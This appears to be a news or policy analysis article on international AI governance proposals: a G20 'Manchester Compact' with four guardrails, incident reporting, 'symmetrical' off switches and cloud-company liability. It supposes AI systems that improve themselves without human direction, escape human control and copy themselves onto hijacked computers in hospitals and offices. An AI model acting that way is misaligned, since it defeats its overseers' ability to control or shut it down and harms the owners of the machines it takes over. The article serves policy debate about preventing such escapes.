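In the same week as Metreweli's speech, Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He said he wanted the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". He proposed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check on them; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

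AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That offer may be more useful than the compact, since few governments could test a frontier model on their own.

The G20's great advantage is that the United States and China are both members, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Agreement can be hard to reach. Britain, for example, declined to sign the communiqué of the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

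Some guardrails would be much easier to agree on than others. Every government can support human control in principle, partly because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems. Incident reporting is more promising, because an agreement can specify what a company must report, to whom and how soon, and everyone can later check whether the company complied. Metreweli and Burnham both asked for incident reporting, and a shared definition of an incident would also make a hotline more useful. Metreweli wants a global approach because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (ABC News, *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026).

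### Off switches and liable landlords

According to the House of Lords Library, the Center for AI Safety wants countries to establish "symmetrical" off switches so that they can quickly shut down AI systems that have escaped human control. "Symmetrical" presumably means that each country would accept the same obligation, so that none would gain an advantage by keeping its own systems running.

The main objection is that rivals would have to trust each other with control over very valuable data centres. If China could shut down American data centres, or the United States could shut down Chinese ones, the switch would be a weapon, and hackers would try hard to steal it. In a milder version, each country would keep its own switch and promise to use it on request. Even then, a government could claim that a rival's best model had escaped, simply to interrupt its training for a week. The agreement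 would need rules about what evidence a request must include and how much the other side has to switch off. Countries might agree to suspend a single server long before they accepted anything larger, because it would cause little disruption.

An off switch for data centres would also miss copies on hijacked computers in hospitals and offices. The organisation's proposal to make cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems would not cover those copies either.

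The main objection to liability is that cloud companies often can't see what their customers are running, and customers pay them partly for that privacy. A company that had to pay for every escaped agent might inspect everybody's work, or refuse small customers it couldn't easily check. Parliament or Congress could limit this risk by making a company liable only if it failed to act promptly on a specific, authenticated warning. The cloud company that waited a day for legal advice, while 64 copies became 1,024, would have to pay for the delay, but one that suspended the server within an hour of the warning would owe nothing, even if the agent had been there for a week.
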